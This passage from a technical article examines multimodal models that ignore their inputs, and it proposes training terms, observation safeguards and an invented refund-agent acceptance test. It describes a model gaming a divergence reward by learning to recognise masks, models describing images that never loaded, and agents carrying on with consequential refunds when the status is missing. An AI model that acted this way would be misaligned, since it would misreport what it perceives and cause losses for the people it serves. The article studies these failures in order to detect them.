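It is less clear that the gain came from following instructions. LIBERO Goal can't be solved without an instruction, but the original model had almost no room to improve there. A model trained without instructions scored 44.7% on RoboCasa, only about eight points below LangForce, so that test depends heavily on other skills. The vegetable trials are better evidence because the robot had to pick the vegetable the user named, though some failures may have come from bad grips.

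The trained version also differs from the formula in that it uses the 64 tokens before the instruction in place of the action. These tokens are computed without access to the instruction or the recorded action, so in principle they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the view. Training may still improve how the model organises the information in the view, but the results don't confirm the theory behind the method.

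Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental fix. If the same kitchen appears in training with many different instructions, a robot that ignores them will fail during training, when the developer can correct it.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the picture

Image models often learn to reason through a method in which the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful reading. *Perception-aware policy optimisation* addresses this by adding a term that compares the model's output on the full picture with its output on a masked one. A suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

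D = Σ P(answer | full picture) × log [P(answer | full picture) / P(answer | masked picture)]

D is zero if masking the picture doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), models built on 3- and 7-billion-parameter bases consistently did better with the extra term than with the standard methods. The gains were larger on questions that depended on the picture, and perception errors fell significantly.

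But a model can increase D without seeing any better. Suppose every dog in the training pictures has four legs and the model always answers "four". If it also answers "four" for masked pictures, D is zero. If it then learns to recognise the mask and gives "four" only a 10% probability when it sees one, D rises to log 10, about 2.3, while its answers on full pictures all remain correct. The model has learned to guess badly when it sees a mask, and it would still answer "four" for a picture of a five-legged dog.

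*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026), which uses a similar objective, separates these two effects:

measured divergence = information the answer takes from the input + error in the masked guess

In the example, the first term is zero because the answer never varies, and the bad guess accounts for all 2.3. The paper argues that training can't easily exploit the second term, because the same network produces both answers and spoiling one would damage the other. That probably makes the shortcut harder to learn, but a network could still learn it by recognising a mask and responding to it differently.

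LangForce guards against a related shortcut. Its objective would also rise if the model became worse at predicting the instruction from the scene, so the researchers prevent that term from updating the model during training. Even so, on LIBERO Goal, the average error in predicting each token of the instruction from the scene rose from 8.51 to 9.47. Lian and colleagues interpret this as healthy uncertainty about the task. But choosing at random among the ten possible instructions would give an error of only log 10, or about 2.3, for the whole instruction. Both models did far worse than that, so the increase could just as well mean that the model's predictions had deteriorated.

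An objective of this kind can also weaken a useful prior. Predicting four legs behind a mask is a sensible guess, but the extra term rewards the model for predicting something else. A larger divergence alone therefore doesn't show that training has improved perception. To find that out, a tester should use conflict tests with new pictures, where only one change in the answer is correct.

### Giving the agent better observations

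Some errors are easier to prevent in the software that supplies the observations. As described earlier, agents reported outdated values when the page text was a few seconds older than the screenshot. A developer can capture the page's structure just before and just after the screenshot, and try again if the two differ. On a page with a running clock they will always differ, so the software should mark such fields as changing and read them again just before the agent uses them. Each capture slows the agent, which matters little before a payment but adds up over hundreds of harmless clicks.

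The software can also remove entries for elements that aren't visible. Human annotators found at least one entry without a valid visual counterpart on 37.4% of the screens in the Android collection that Zhang and colleagues used. But the filter could also remove a button that the agent may have to scroll to.

Structured state is useful when it comes from the program that controls the fact. For example, an agent can check whether a file was saved more reliably by reading it back than by interpreting an icon. When the screen is too blurred to read, correct structured state can help, but models usually repeat false state as well. A developer should therefore decide which source is authoritative for each fact and keep outdated copies out of the prompt.

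An action can also include what the agent expects to find. The agent might send "click element 7, labelled Save", and the software would reject the action if element 7 now had another label. This catches changes in the list's numbering since the agent last looked, but not labels that are wrong in the list itself, which still have to be checked against the pixels.

When an input is missing, the software should report an error instead of giving the model the task. It should also count the images it has loaded and never tell the model that an image is attached before it has loaded, since this encourages models to describe a picture that isn't there. Stopping whenever the count is zero would prevent models from inventing descriptions of failed uploads, and the check would need no model calls. However, the check wouldn't detect a black image or a picture of the wrong patient.

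An error message may not be enough, because a model can detect that an input is missing and continue anyway, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did. The software should also block any consequential action that depends on the missing input until someone supplies it.

### An acceptance test for a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle returns. The agent opens each request and checks whether the warehouse has received the item. It issues a refund if the status is "Received" and holds the request if it is "Not received". This example and all the numbers below are invented.

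The shop handles 10,000 requests a month, and the item has arrived in 96% of them. A wrong refund loses $60 and a needless hold loses $2 of staff time. Before testing, the shop sets these requirements:

- **Blind run.** With the status removed from the screenshot and the page's structure, the agent must hold all 200 requests and report that the status is missing.
- **Conflict test.** In 100 pairs of pages that differ only in the status, the agent must make the right decision on both pages in at least 98 pairs. In 100 further requests, the screenshot shows "Not received" but the structure has an old "Received". The agent may refund at most two of these.
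- **Atypical cases.** In 300 real requests where the item had not arrived, the agent may issue at most one refund.
- **Typical cases.** In 480 real requests where the item had arrived, the agent may hold at most 15.

The limit is one refund in 300 because the shop wants to miss fewer than 2% of these cases. An agent that missed exactly 2% would have only about a 2% chance of making at most one mistake in 300, so it would be unlikely to pass by luck.

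The tester also runs 500 random requests, 480 typical and 20 atypical. The shop first tests the agent as delivered. It then adds a stop when the status is missing, a new screenshot before each refund, and a check that refuses the refund if the cropped screenshot doesn't show "Received".

| Test | As delivered | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests decided correctly | 492 of 500 (98.4%) | 490 of 500 (98.0%) |
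| Held with the status removed | 50 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Status pairs with both decisions right | 71 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Refunds when the sources disagreed | 55 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Refunds in atypical cases | 90 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Holds in typical cases | 2 of 480 | 10 of 480 |

On the random requests, the delivered agent looks slightly better, with a score of 98.4%. But when the tester hides the status and requires a decision, the agent refunds everything and still scores 96%. Seeing the status therefore adds only 2.4 points to this blind score, out of a possible 4. Corrected for guessing, the agent's score is 2.4/4, or 60%.

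The shop would lose much less each month with the checks. The delivered agent would refund 30% of the 400 items that hadn't arrived, losing $7,200, and its 40 needless holds would add $80, for a total of $7,280. With the checks, the shop would expect to lose about $80 on one or two wrong refunds and $400 on 200 needless holds. Even if the checks added two model calls to every request at one cent each, the total would be about $680.

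Each test can catch a failure that the others could miss. An agent that held every request would pass the blind run and the atypical cases but fail the status pairs and the typical cases. An agent that looked only for a warehouse date might do well on real atypical requests, because their pages also lack one, but it would fail the status pairs, where only the status changes.

Once the software stops requests that have no status, the model never sees them, so a perfect score on the blind run doesn't measure the model. The tester should also try blurring the status instead of removing it, which the software might not detect, and check whether the agent still refuses to pay.

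The developer shouldn't see the test requests, and the shop should draw new ones whenever the model, the page or the prompt changes. It should also keep sampling after launch. If 5,000 customers start requesting refunds before posting their items, "Not received" will no longer be unusual, and the shop will need to recalculate both the blind score and the expected losses.
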